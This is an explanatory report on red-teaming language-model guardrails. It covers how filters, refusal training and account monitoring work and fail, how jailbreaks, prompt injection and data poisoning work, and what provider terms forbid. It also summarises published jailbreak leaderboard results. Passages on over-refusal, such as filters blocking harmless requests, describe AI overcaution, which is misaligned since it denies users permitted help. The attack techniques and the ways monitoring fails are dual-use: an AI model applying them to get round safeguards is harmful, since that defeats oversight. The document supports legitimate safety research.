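# Testing the guardrails of language models when provider terms forbid it

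## What guardrails, red teaming and provider terms are

Most people use large language models as hosted services, sending requests to a company's servers, usually through an account. The company that runs the model is its provider, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude and Google for Gemini. Providers build guardrails around their models, meaning any measures that stop a model from giving prohibited help, such as instructions for a weapon. They also set provider terms, a contract that comes with a usage policy listing what users may and may not do. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

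Suppose a chemist at a university wants to know whether a chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent. If she asks it outright, it will almost certainly refuse, but that is weak evidence about what a determined person could get from it. To find out, she has to reword and disguise the request as that person would, and keep trying when those attempts fail. Provider terms generally prohibit this. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that company policies do not let researchers bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

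### The layers of a guardrail

A commercial chatbot usually has several guardrails, and a request meets them in a rough order.

A user's request first reaches an input filter, typically a classifier that scores how likely a text is to be harmful and blocks anything above a chosen threshold. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two common ways to make one. A developer can instruct an ordinary language model to judge whether a text is harmful, or train a model specially to do this, as Meta did with Llama Guard and Google with ShieldGemma. The filter fails if it passes a harmful request, for instance because the user has split the task into steps that each look innocent. It also fails if it blocks a harmless request, an error that ordinary users notice more.

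A provider could stop more attacks by setting a threshold that interrupts more requests, but at some point customers would leave. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's filters refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its use in practice. Its replacement flags 0.05%. On a hypothetical service with ten million requests a day, the earlier version would interrupt 38,000 and the replacement 5,000.

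If a harmful request passes the filter, refusal training may still lead the model to decline it. After its first round of training, on vast amounts of text, a model has broad abilities but no built-in safety rules. Developers then train it further on examples of declining harmful requests. They also reward it for answers that human raters prefer, or that another AI model prefers when it applies a set of written principles. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods change the model's surface behaviour but leave its underlying capabilities in place. The model therefore retains its knowledge of chemistry, for example, and can use it to answer a harmful request when refusal training fails.

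Developers try to close such gaps with adversarial training, in which they collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert review of the evidence, points out that developers need specific examples of failure before they can train against them. Providers therefore have a practical reason to want people to attack their models, even if their terms prohibit it.

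If the model does answer, an output filter checks the text, often while the model is still producing it, so that the system can cut the answer off partway. The filter can miss answers that look harmless on their own but are harmful in light of the question. Cunningham and colleagues found enough of these answers that they replaced the separate input and output filters with a single classifier, which scores the request and then keeps scoring the answer in light of it. Running a large classifier on everything takes a lot of computation, so they put a lighter check in front, and in one version only about a tenth of the traffic went on to the large classifier. In the final design, the lighter check is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works from the model's internal activations. Describing the system as an input filter, a model and an output filter is therefore somewhat simplified.

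Account monitoring targets the user rather than the text and works on a longer timescale. The provider looks for patterns across many requests and may have staff review conversations that an automated system has flagged. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate that user's access. These measures cannot take back an answer the user already has. Monitoring fails when it misses someone who spreads the work thinly enough, and also when it catches the chemist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the second problem as a known drawback, since enforcement against malicious users can also hinder useful safety research.

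Providers stack these measures because none is reliable alone, a strategy engineers call defence in depth. According to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the major laboratories have increasingly converged on it. How much stacking helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. For example, if refusal training fails on one harmful request in ten, the output filter also misses one in ten, and the two sets of misses are unrelated, one harmful request in a hundred gets past both. If both layers miss the same requests, one in ten still gets through and the filter adds nothing. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports a finding close to the second case.

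An outside tester also usually cannot tell which layer stopped her. Longpre and colleagues note that a filter may have caught the input, the model may have refused, or the user interface may have cut the answer short. A blocked request therefore shows that some layer worked, but not which one. A harmful answer is more informative, because every layer that acts in real time must have let the request through. The provider may still close the account a week later. A study that attacks a model with its filters switched off tests refusal training rather than the product that the public uses.

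### Jailbreaks, injections and poisoned data

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its guardrails are meant to prevent. Most jailbreaks work only on some requests, or only some of the time. Researchers worry more about a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the harmful requests in a domain, because an attacker can reuse it for each new question. The threshold for calling a jailbreak universal varies, sometimes within a single paper, so a reader comparing two studies has to check it first. For example, Cunningham and colleagues adopt a definition that requires success on a majority of the target questions, but the main claim in their abstract is about attacks that succeed on all eight of their questions.

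Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking, but it is a different attack. The person typing is the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas a prompt injection, in the sense used here, places a hostile instruction in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a file of code. For example, a user becomes the victim when they ask an assistant to summarise a page containing a hidden command to forward their mail, and the assistant carries it out. The danger grows as models browse and operate other software.

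These terms are not used consistently, however. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the hidden-command kind "indirect prompt injection" and also includes a direct kind, in which the attacker addresses the model. Anthropic names jailbreaking and prompt injection together in one prohibition. The distinction still matters for a tester, because someone who plants a hostile page and has her own assistant read it is attacking only herself, while a page left on the open web could reach strangers.

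Unlike these two attacks, attacks through training data change the model itself. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Some providers sell it as a service, in which a customer uploads examples, say of legal drafting, and gets back a version of the model adapted to them. Data poisoning means adding chosen examples to a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker could plant these examples in web text that a developer later collects, or put them in a fine-tuning file. In a slide presentation for NIST, Vassilev classes poisoning as a training-time attack and says fine-tuning may also be susceptible to it.

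A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model on bad examples ordinarily spoils only her own version, while someone who poisoned the training text of a general model would affect everyone who used it. The developer could not easily undo that damage without training the model again.

### Four kinds of tester

In computer security, as Longpre and colleagues explain, the term "red team" referred to a group authorised to imitate an attacker. In AI, the term now also covers outsiders who test a released product, with or without the company's consent.

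The provider's own staff can see the most, because they can test a model before release, try each layer separately and compare the results with the system's logs. Contracted evaluators are outside specialists whom the provider brings in, often before release as well. In a bounty, the provider names a target and pays participants who reach it. When Anthropic tested its classifiers this way, it gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and defined what counted as an answer. Independent researchers are all other serious testers, from academics to journalists, whose work the provider does not commission, pay for or control.

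These people differ less in skill than in who decides what they do. An employer assigns its staff their tests and approves what they publish. A contractor works to an agreed scope, and the agreement normally determines what it may say afterwards. Bounty participants can devise their own methods, but the organiser chooses the question and the programme's rules govern disclosure. Nobody has similar control over an independent researcher, who can study a question the company would rather leave alone and publish an answer that embarrasses it without asking anyone. She does, however, need permission for the attack itself. According to a post by several of the same researchers for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, only a relatively small group of people chosen by the companies have that permission for models already in public use.

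The case for independent testing rests mainly on who selects the testers. Longpre and colleagues argue that a company has a conflict of interest when it picks its own evaluators, and that in-house teams may be too small and too alike to anticipate what a worldwide public will do with a model. This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't make outsiders better testers in every respect. They usually lack the logs or internal access that a rigorous diagnosis needs, and they cannot examine a model before it ships. The Frontier Model Forum mentions one possible remedy, in which a developer gives safety researchers a version of a model with reduced refusal training. However, the developer then decides who qualifies, which makes the testing less independent.

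### How a usage policy becomes part of a contract

A usage policy has legal force because another document makes it part of a contract. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside Europe, anyone who uses the services agrees to the terms, which require compliance with the company's usage policies. OpenAI's *Business Terms* bind businesses and developers when they sign up, and "refer to and incorporate" the same policies. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) state that they form a contract that includes the usage policy, and a person accepts them by accessing the service. Separate commercial terms cover customers who connect their own software to Claude.

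Providers treat a researcher's first request as agreement to the usage policy, even if she has signed nothing and never opened the policy. Breaking one of its rules is therefore also a breach of the agreement, and the provider can respond by closing her account or, in principle, by suing.

The rules can also change during a project, so researchers who began within them might have to check them again before the study ends. OpenAI has announced changes to its usage policies that take effect on 20 November 2026. Under its terms for individuals, the company gives at least 30 days' notice of changes to those terms that materially disadvantage users. Other changes to the terms apply as soon as OpenAI posts them, and anyone who disagrees with a change must stop using the service.

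Anthropic's policy applies even more broadly, to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use Claude inside another company's app and may have no account with Anthropic. Whether such a person has made a contract with Anthropic is a separate legal question that the policy's definition of a user cannot settle.

### Hosted models and models on one's own computer

A security researcher can attack a word processor on their own computer, disconnected from the internet. The software may carry a licence, but the attack affects nobody else's computer and the maker need not learn of it. Testing a hosted model is more like testing a bank's website, because each attempt runs on the provider's machines, under the provider's terms, and usually through an account that the provider can close. The provider can also change the model between tests, which makes a result hard for anyone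 else to check.

An open-weight model is much closer to the word processor. Its developer publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone with adequate hardware can download and run it. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are examples. The tester can keep one version fixed, inspect its internal workings and retrain it, and no provider monitors her or can cut off her access. She may still be bound by a licence; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the conditions on Meta's Llama models as restrictive. People who want to remove the safeguards have the same freedom, and a developer cannot recall weights once others have copied them.

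A hosted model that customers may fine-tune falls between these two. The provider keeps the weights, but users can influence them through the examples they upload, which makes attacks through training data possible.

Researchers can avoid the contracts by testing open-weight models, and many do. Flaws they find in an open model can point to flaws in similar closed ones. But the download contains only the model and its refusal training, not the filters and account monitoring that a provider runs around its own service. The chemist's question was about a particular chatbot with all its guardrails in place, and that full set exists only on the provider's servers.

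## What the terms forbid, clause by clause

A researcher who disguises a forbidden request breaches both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms unless she has permission. But the two companies word their bans differently, and for less obvious kinds of research, whether there is a breach depends on the wording. Anthropic has one clause on guardrails, in the version of its usage policy that takes effect on 12 November 2026. OpenAI has one in its terms for individuals and two more in its *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November. The social network X added its own in January 2026, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb. For Google, DeepSeek and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, the most useful account is *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), which compares five providers' terms as they stood in November 2025.

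| Terms | What the clause forbids | Does intent matter? | Who can allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | Bypassing or interfering with restrictions or guardrails, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection | The bypass must be intentional | Anthropic, in advance |
| OpenAI, usage policies | Unsolicited safety testing; circumventing safeguards | No mention of intent | OpenAI, case by case, for specific partners |
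| OpenAI, terms for individuals | Bypassing protective measures or safety mitigations | No mention of intent | The clause names nobody |
| X, as reported by PiunikaWeb | Jailbreaking, prompt engineering and prompt injection | The user must intend to override safety controls | Not reported |
| Google, DeepSeek and xAI, as reported by Davidson and colleagues | Platform abuse, which often includes breaching guardrails | Not reported | Not reported |

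### Intent, and what counts as a test

Anthropic's clause covers only intentional bypassing, so a user who gets a harmful answer by accident has not broken it. A researcher who deliberately bypasses a guardrail breaks the clause whatever her reasons, unless Anthropic has approved the work beforehand.

Anthropic has widened this clause since 2024. In its June 2024 policy, Anthropic forbade bypassing restrictions to get harmful outputs, unless it had approved the use. In the current version, asking for harmful output is only one example of a bypass. Someone who bypasses a filter to measure how often it blocks innocent questions, and never asks for anything dangerous, now has almost no argument that the clause doesn't apply to them, although they had a good one under the old text.

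A failed jailbreak is a less clear case, since the user has not bypassed anything, but the words "interfere with" may be broad enough to cover the attempt. Anthropic states that running into a block is not in itself a sign of a violation. That should reassure a chemist who asks a question once, in plain words, but it is less reassuring if she has tried forty disguised versions of it.

OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is harder to interpret, because OpenAI does not define the phrase. On a broad reading, it covers any safety test the company hasn't asked for, even one that doesn't bypass any safeguards. A student who sends ChatGPT 500 openly harmful requests and counts the refusals would then be in breach. But the same policy's rules on training other models allow people to use OpenAI's models for research, evaluation and benchmarking, and a count of refusals is a benchmark as well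 as a safety test.

The phrase might instead have a narrower meaning, banning only the use of ChatGPT to probe other people's systems without permission. The list it appears in mostly concerns harm to others, including breaking into their computer systems. The broad reading seems likelier, because the next item in the list is circumventing OpenAI's own safeguards. The student can't be sure that she is allowed to count refusals, and the chemist's disguised requests fall under the ban on circumvention on either reading.

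OpenAI's terms for individuals also leave a little room for argument. They ban bypassing safety mitigations as an example of "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity", and a researcher could argue that a careful test is none of these. That argument is weak because the list includes the act itself, with no condition about harm. Whether any of these clauses would bind her in court is a separate question.

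X bans prompt engineering only when the purpose is to override safety controls. Without that condition, the clause would cover most people who use a chatbot with any care, because "prompt engineering" ordinarily means wording a request well. There is less evidence about the other companies. Davidson and colleagues found terms on platform abuse at all five providers and report that these "often" dealt with breaching guardrails, so it is unclear whether Google, DeepSeek and xAI each had such a rule.

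### Where the research exceptions sit

Anthropic's policy contains an exception for security research that is easy to mistake for permission to jailbreak Claude. It comes at the end of the section on computer and network systems, which forbids acts such as exploiting vulnerabilities without the owner's authorisation, and it applies only to that section. Anthropic states there that "this section" does not prohibit security research on systems the user owns or operates, research the system's owner has authorised, or research within an authorised bug bounty or disclosure policy.

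The exception therefore lets a security engineer use Claude to look for security flaws in her own company's website, but not in Claude's guardrails, because the guardrail clause is in a separate section on abuse of Anthropic's platform, where the only exception is prior authorisation. If Claude refuses to help, she needs Anthropic's permission to get round the refusal, even if she has the website owner's. Anthropic also runs verification programmes that adjust some safeguards for approved users.

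Anthropic's new policy makes another exception for researchers. It forbids sustained and needless cruelty towards the company's models, but according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, the company explained that this rule does not apply to model testing and research. The rule itself does not state this exception, which also does not extend to the guardrail clause. A psychologist could insult Claude for an hour to see how its tone changes, but she would need authorisation to use the insults to wear down its refusals.

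OpenAI has no equivalent exception for research. Its policy now includes a provision on approved uses, which was not in the 2025 version, that allows OpenAI to grant "specific partners" case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions. OpenAI considers who the partner is, what the partner wants to do and which safeguards would apply, and may require a written agreement. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, so one laboratory's permission would not cover another laboratory repeating its experiment. OpenAI does not list the restrictions it may lift, and its only worked example concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

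Some institutions may already have permission. OpenAI confirms in *We're updating our Usage Policies*, its summary of the 2026 changes, that existing agreements still apply, including any express permissions in them. A university with a negotiated contract should therefore read that contract before the public policy. An ordinary teaching account does not include such permission. OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026), which cover schoolteachers and university lecturers, repeat the ban on bypassing safety mitigations with no exception for academic work, and restrict the account to educational purposes.

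### The exemption that OpenAI removed

OpenAI's policy used to be more permissive. An earlier version, copied on WiredWhite's website, includes a rule headed "Respect our safeguards", which forbade users to circumvent safeguards, with two exceptions. One was for work that OpenAI supported, such as that of experts in its Red Teaming Network. The other, which didn't require researchers to ask permission first, was for circumvention "related to research conducted in accordance with our Sharing & Publication Policy".

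The exemption probably dates from 10 January 2024. OpenAI reorganised its policy that day around a set of "universal" prohibitions, according to *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms. The rule is in a numbered list of general rules, which suggests that it was part of this change. But Bai does not mention the exemption, and some of the prohibitions reworded older rules, so the exemption may be older.

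The exemption pointed to OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, which asked little of researchers. The policy welcomes publications about the weaknesses of OpenAI's models and asks researchers to report any safety or security issue immediately through the company's disclosure programme. Its list of important research directions includes red teaming and the behaviour of models under adversarial inputs. Someone who jailbroke a model in mid-2024, reported the flaw and then published could fairly claim to have followed the rules. Even so, Longpre and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that leading companies' terms prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws, and that researchers feared suspension or a lawsuit. One company's exemption had evidently not reassured them.

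OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, already banned unsolicited safety testing and circumventing safeguards, and no longer made an exception for research. OpenAI may have removed the exception then or in an earlier revision of 29 January 2025. Its changelog does not settle which. It describes the January revision as clarifying prohibitions under applicable laws and the October one as creating a single set of policies for all products, and neither entry mentions research. The 2026 revision did not restore the exception.

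The exemption is gone, but OpenAI still requires individual users to follow its sharing and publication policy. That policy encourages red-teaming research, while another OpenAI document forbids safety testing that the company has not solicited. A researcher could cite the encouragement as evidence of good faith, but she has to comply with both documents, and the invitation to publish does not permit her to circumvent guardrails. The policy is also out of date, since its suggested acknowledgement for authors still refers to GPT-3, a model from 2020.

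### Clauses that catch research indirectly

A study can breach the terms without getting past any guardrail. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether account monitoring would detect a harmful task split among five accounts. Anthropic forbids creating multiple accounts to avoid detection or circumvent guardrails, so running the experiment breaches the policy even if the monitoring works perfectly and she obtains nothing. Anthropic also forbids using another account to get around a ban, or giving a banned person access. If it suspends her, a colleague who lends her a login also breaches the terms. OpenAI's terms for individuals forbid all login sharing.

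Automated collection is a problem mainly on the consumer product. OpenAI forbids individual users from extracting data or output "automatically or programmatically", which covers a script that types questions into ChatGPT and saves the answers, even if the questions are harmless. OpenAI also sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly to a model. The API comes under separate business terms, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require customers to use it in line with the technical documentation. Paying for API access therefore avoids the problem, but it changes what the researcher is testing, because the model may not have the same filters there as in ChatGPT.

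OpenAI's terms for individuals also forbid attempts to reverse engineer its services or discover their underlying components, including its models and systems, except where the law overrides the ban. A tester who systematically varied her requests to find out which layer had blocked them would arguably be trying to discover an underlying component. The 2026 usage policies also ban extracting "protected reasoning" by reverse engineering or by circumventing safeguards. OpenAI does not define the term, but it presumably means the reasoning a model produces before its answer, which users do not see in full. Anyone studying whether that reasoning matches the answer would have to be careful how they obtained it.

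Rules on training matter because researchers often want to use the answers they collect. The chemist might gather harmful answers from several chatbots and use them to train a filter that recognises such answers. Anthropic forbids using its outputs to train any AI model without prior authorisation, so she would need permission even though her purpose is protective. OpenAI restricts training only for models meant as alternatives to or substitutes for its own models or services. Her filter probably isn't one, although OpenAI provides moderation tools to developers and could argue that her filter is a substitute for them.

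She might also publish the answers as a dataset. OpenAI's restriction covers evaluation outputs that someone later uses or supplies to train a substitute model, even if the person responsible for the outputs trains nothing. If a rival company trained on the dataset, it is unclear how much OpenAI would blame her.

Anthropic's policy also forbids users from circumventing the guardrails or terms of other platforms. Having Claude write jailbreaks for a competitor's chatbot therefore breaches Anthropic's terms. Unlike the clause on Anthropic's own guardrails, this rule has no exception for authorised work. Read literally, it applies even if the competitor has invited the test, though the researcher could reasonably answer that she is then not circumventing anything.

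Anthropic also forbids users to influence the answers of search engines and AI systems by planting material that gives a false impression of who wrote it, where it came from or whether it is independent. The policy's example is a network of websites that pose as unaffiliated sources and confirm one another. The rule did not appear in the June 2024 policy. It covers only deception about who is speaking, so it doesn't apply to a page that openly names its author, even if the page is there to test a chatbot. But if the page contains false claims, Anthropic's separate rules on disinformation may apply.

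### Buying access through an intermediary

Restrictions on red teaming can apply even when researchers reach models through a reseller. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, forbids customers to red-team any model on its platform without prior approval because, according to its documentation page *Red Teaming*, most providers' terms do not support the practice. The ban covers jailbreaking, prompt injection and any other attempt to make a model behave in ways that violate its terms of service. It has no exception for open-weight models, so customers need approval to attack a model on OpenRouter even if they could download it and attack it freely at home.

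OpenRouter requires applicants to describe their research, the models and providers they want to test, the kinds of technique they will use and their timetable. It generally takes five business days to respond and makes no guarantees. If customers test without approval, the provider may ban them, or OpenRouter may restrict their access to certain models or close their accounts. A single unapproved experiment on one company's model could therefore end their access to all the others through OpenRouter.

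OpenRouter describes approval as a chance to coordinate with providers, but does not say that its approval counts as theirs. Anthropic requires authorisation "from Anthropic", and its policy covers people who use Claude through authorised resellers. A careful researcher would ask OpenRouter to confirm in writing that each provider has agreed. Resellers also have more reason to be strict, because OpenAI's November 2026 policy requires any service that gives third parties direct access to its models to get OpenAI's approval first.

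### Davidson and colleagues' comparison

Almost everything above comes from two companies' documents. Davidson and colleagues, at the University of Bath and Bath Spa University, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They started by listing every clause in Anthropic's terms, because these were the most comprehensive, then checked the other companies' terms against the list and added any clause that Anthropic lacked. They grouped the clauses into 15 categories and marked which companies had terms in each.

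Anthropic has terms in all 15 categories, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in eight and xAI in seven. Only four categories are covered by all five companies: illegal activities, violence or hatred, child safety and platform abuse. These totals are a poor measure of strictness because Davidson and colleagues took the categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings, which favours those two companies, and gave the same mark for one vague sentence as for a page of detail. They acknowledge that Google has only a few specific clauses within each category. The table and the text also disagree in places. According to the text, all five companies have some language on fraud, deception or scams, but in the table DeepSeek has no mark for fraud.

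Google's terms were the hardest to determine. The team found separate terms for the Gemini API and for Google's APIs in general, and a policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. It was not obvious which applied to a given product. Researchers testing Gemini face the same difficulty before they send any requests.

The limits the paper acknowledges include that it is a snapshot of five providers and that nobody interviewed the researchers affected. Meta and Mistral are not among the five. The main table is also incomplete for guardrail testing, because it records prohibitions but has no column for exceptions. This matters because Davidson and colleagues conclude that published research on poisoning models and breaching guardrails, which they call critically important, "would be prohibited" whether or not it counts as red teaming. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to fix this.

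### Five studies tested against the terms

The claim is too broad. It leaves out that both Anthropic and OpenAI can give permission, and it treats poisoning as one activity when the terms apply very differently depending on where the poisoning happens. Five simple studies, all by a researcher without permission, show where the claim holds.

In the simplest case, a tester types jailbreaks into Claude and ChatGPT by hand. She breaches Anthropic's guardrail clause, OpenAI's ban on circumventing safeguards, and the matching ban in OpenAI's terms for individuals. On the broad reading, she is also conducting unsolicited safety testing, even if every attempt fails.

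If she automates the work and sends thousands of attempts through each company's API, the claim still holds, because both usage policies apply to developers as well as to people using the apps. Automation is not a separate breach, since APIs are meant for software, but her choice of tools might add one. If she has Claude write the attacks on OpenAI's model, she also breaks Anthropic's rule about other platforms' guardrails, and if she trains an attacking model on Claude's replies, she needs authorisation for that too.

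The terms are less clear about poisoned fine-tuning on a hosted model, as when a researcher uploads a file of bad examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Neither company's usage policy mentions data poisoning. OpenAI's service terms mention fine-tuning files only in a provision about who pays when a third party claims infringement. Whether she breaches the terms therefore depends on what the examples do. If they are meant to weaken the model's refusals, she is circumventing safeguards, and the general clause applies.

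But she might plant a harmless quirk instead, such as a habit of answering in verse whenever a certain word appears, to learn how few examples it takes. The altered model gives no prohibited help and its refusals are intact. She would still violate the ban on unsolicited safety testing if the broad reading is correct. She would also violate the terms if she disguised her examples to get them past the provider's screening of uploaded files, because the screening is itself a protective measure.

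In the fourth study she publishes web pages containing an invented fact and waits to see whether chatbots repeat it. If she writes the pages herself, writing and publishing them breaches neither company's policy, because usage policies govern the use of a provider's products. If she has Claude generate a dozen sites that pretend to be independent of one another, she breaches Anthropic's rule on seeding. Asking ChatGPT about the invented fact could again count as unsolicited safety testing. Asking Claude an ordinary question bypasses no guardrail, unless she has hidden instructions in the pages. The experiment is then a prompt injection, which Anthropic's guardrail clause lists. Davidson and colleagues' claim is therefore right about only some versions of this study.

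The claim is false for the last study, in which she downloads an open-weight model and poisons it on her own computer. She is not using a hosted service, so no provider's usage policy for one applies to the poisoning. She does have to check the model's licence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that developers of open-weight models increasingly release them under licences with a standard set of use restrictions. Those restrictions are aimed at dangerous uses. Damaging a private copy to study the damage is not obviously a dangerous use, but whether it is allowed depends on the licence's wording.

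Even when she trains a model on her own machine, a hosted provider's terms can apply if she uses that provider's model to generate her training data. If she asks Claude to write the poisoned examples, she is using its outputs to train a model and needs Anthropic's authorisation. If she uses an OpenAI model instead, the restriction on training applies only if she intends her deliberately broken model to substitute for one of OpenAI's, which is unlikely. If she writes the examples herself, the licence is the only one of these documents she still has to read.

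## Breaking guardrails through prompts: what published tests found

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against the leading models of four providers. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two providers' models and none in the other two's. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in unusual detail, which matters because the same model can look strong or weak depending on how the tester sets up the test.

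### How researchers build a test

The attack success rate in a jailbreak test depends on the harmful requests, the attacks that disguise them, the judge that decides whether each answer is harmful, and the rule for what counts as success.

Timm and colleagues used 360 requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half openly state a harmful purpose. The other half are technical questions that state no purpose but ask for information that is dangerous in itself. The team avoided requests that are harmful only because of the stated motive, since an attacker can leave the motive out. The type of request affected results even without a jailbreak. When the team sent each request ten times as written, Grok 4.5 answered none of the 180 openly malicious ones but 15 of the 180 technical ones.

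The choice of attacks makes a much larger difference. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of randomly assembled attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of those an expert assembled from the same components.

Academic studies have often counted an answer as harmful if it began by agreeing to help. That test no longer works, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, because OpenAI now trains its models to respond helpfully but leave out the dangerous part. A question about building explosives, for example, might get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians. FAR.AI instead had a language model score each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained.

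The team labelled 600 answers by hand to check this judge. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, too low to count as universal under FAR.AI's rule. The published counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The rule for success also has to specify how many tries the attacker gets. If an attack works 5% of the time and each try is independent, 15 tries give a 54% chance of at least one success, so a test could report either figure for the same model. Some tests also give partial credit. In Scale AI's *Fortress*, three judge models answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about each response, and a response that gets "yes" on two of five questions adds 40% to that item's risk score. A stricter rule would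 record the same response as a failed attack.

A test made up entirely of harmful requests also can't show whether a model refuses too much. Fortress pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic. Among the older models it tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 13 out of 100 but refused 21% of the harmless requests, while DeepSeek's R1 scored 74 and refused 0.5%. FAR.AI's test included no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have tied for first. Gleave encountered this excessive caution when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented. The service treated this as a biology question and switched him to another Claude model.

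### From gibberish to social engineering

Andy Zou and colleagues shaped much of this field with a 2023 paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used an automated search on open-weight models to find strings of apparent gibberish that made a model comply when added to a harmful request. The same string could work on many requests and on commercial models whose internals the researchers had never seen. This suggested that attackers would keep the advantage, because anyone could develop an attack on a free model and then use it on a paid one. Gleave shared that pessimism for most of a decade. He now says that the searches still work but that their results carry over less reliably, because companies' training methods have diverged. He also thinks defenders can win, at least when an attacker needs long and detailed help. Some attacks still carry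 over, however. The security company Mindgard found that a simple prompt that got violent and sexual images out of ChatGPT also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques for breaking guardrails, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Some hide the request inside another task, some add false authority or an invented persona, some change how the text is written, and some follow up after the model's first answer. Gleave compares many of the best techniques to social engineering "a rather credulous individual". Few techniques work on their own, but there are more than 100 million valid combinations.

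The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer specified another 500. The team tested each attack in up to three stages. It first tried the attack on eight requests in each domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. In each remaining domain, the attack then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests. The team ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted any that worked on at least three quarters of them as a universal jailbreak.

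| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,200 |

This table includes attacks that were universal in at least one of the five domains. Most of the random attacks worked in only one domain, while many of the expert's worked in three or more. The expert had to spread the attacks evenly over 23 basic strategies and did not tailor them to any model, so a less restricted expert would probably have found more.

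FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, states that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain, which conflicts with the full report. Errors by the judge may explain part of the biology result, since it missed a third of the true jailbreaks in that domain. Those misses can't have been spread evenly, because then even an attack that always worked would have scored about 67% and failed, yet the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks in the earlier Grok 4.3. There is also direct evidence that defences were stronger in biology. Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of undisguised biology requests before the model produced anything, and Grok's blocked more than 80%, while neither blocked any undisguised cyber requests.

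According to Gleave, companies started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it. Dangerous knowledge is also easier to separate from legitimate knowledge in biology than in chemistry, where much of what is needed to make dangerous substances has ordinary industrial uses. If he is right, the two companies knew how to build stronger guardrails but had not yet extended them beyond biology.

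Filters in Anthropic's service blocked every undisguised request to Fable 5, in all five domains, before the model generated any text. The result therefore reflects the whole product, and it is unclear how well Fable 5's refusal training would have worked without the filters.

FAR.AI has used the test to set a standard for developers, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily found combination of these techniques reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues claim that a model which fails lacks defences that competitors already use, but not that a model which passes is secure. This is persuasive, since Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also withstood all 1,500 attacks. But the standard doesn't limit how many harmless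 requests a developer may block to meet it. There is no agreed alternative either, at least for biological misuse, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI.

### What the dollar figures measure

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This is a strange measure of an attacker's costs, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten successes may all be minor variations on the same trick.

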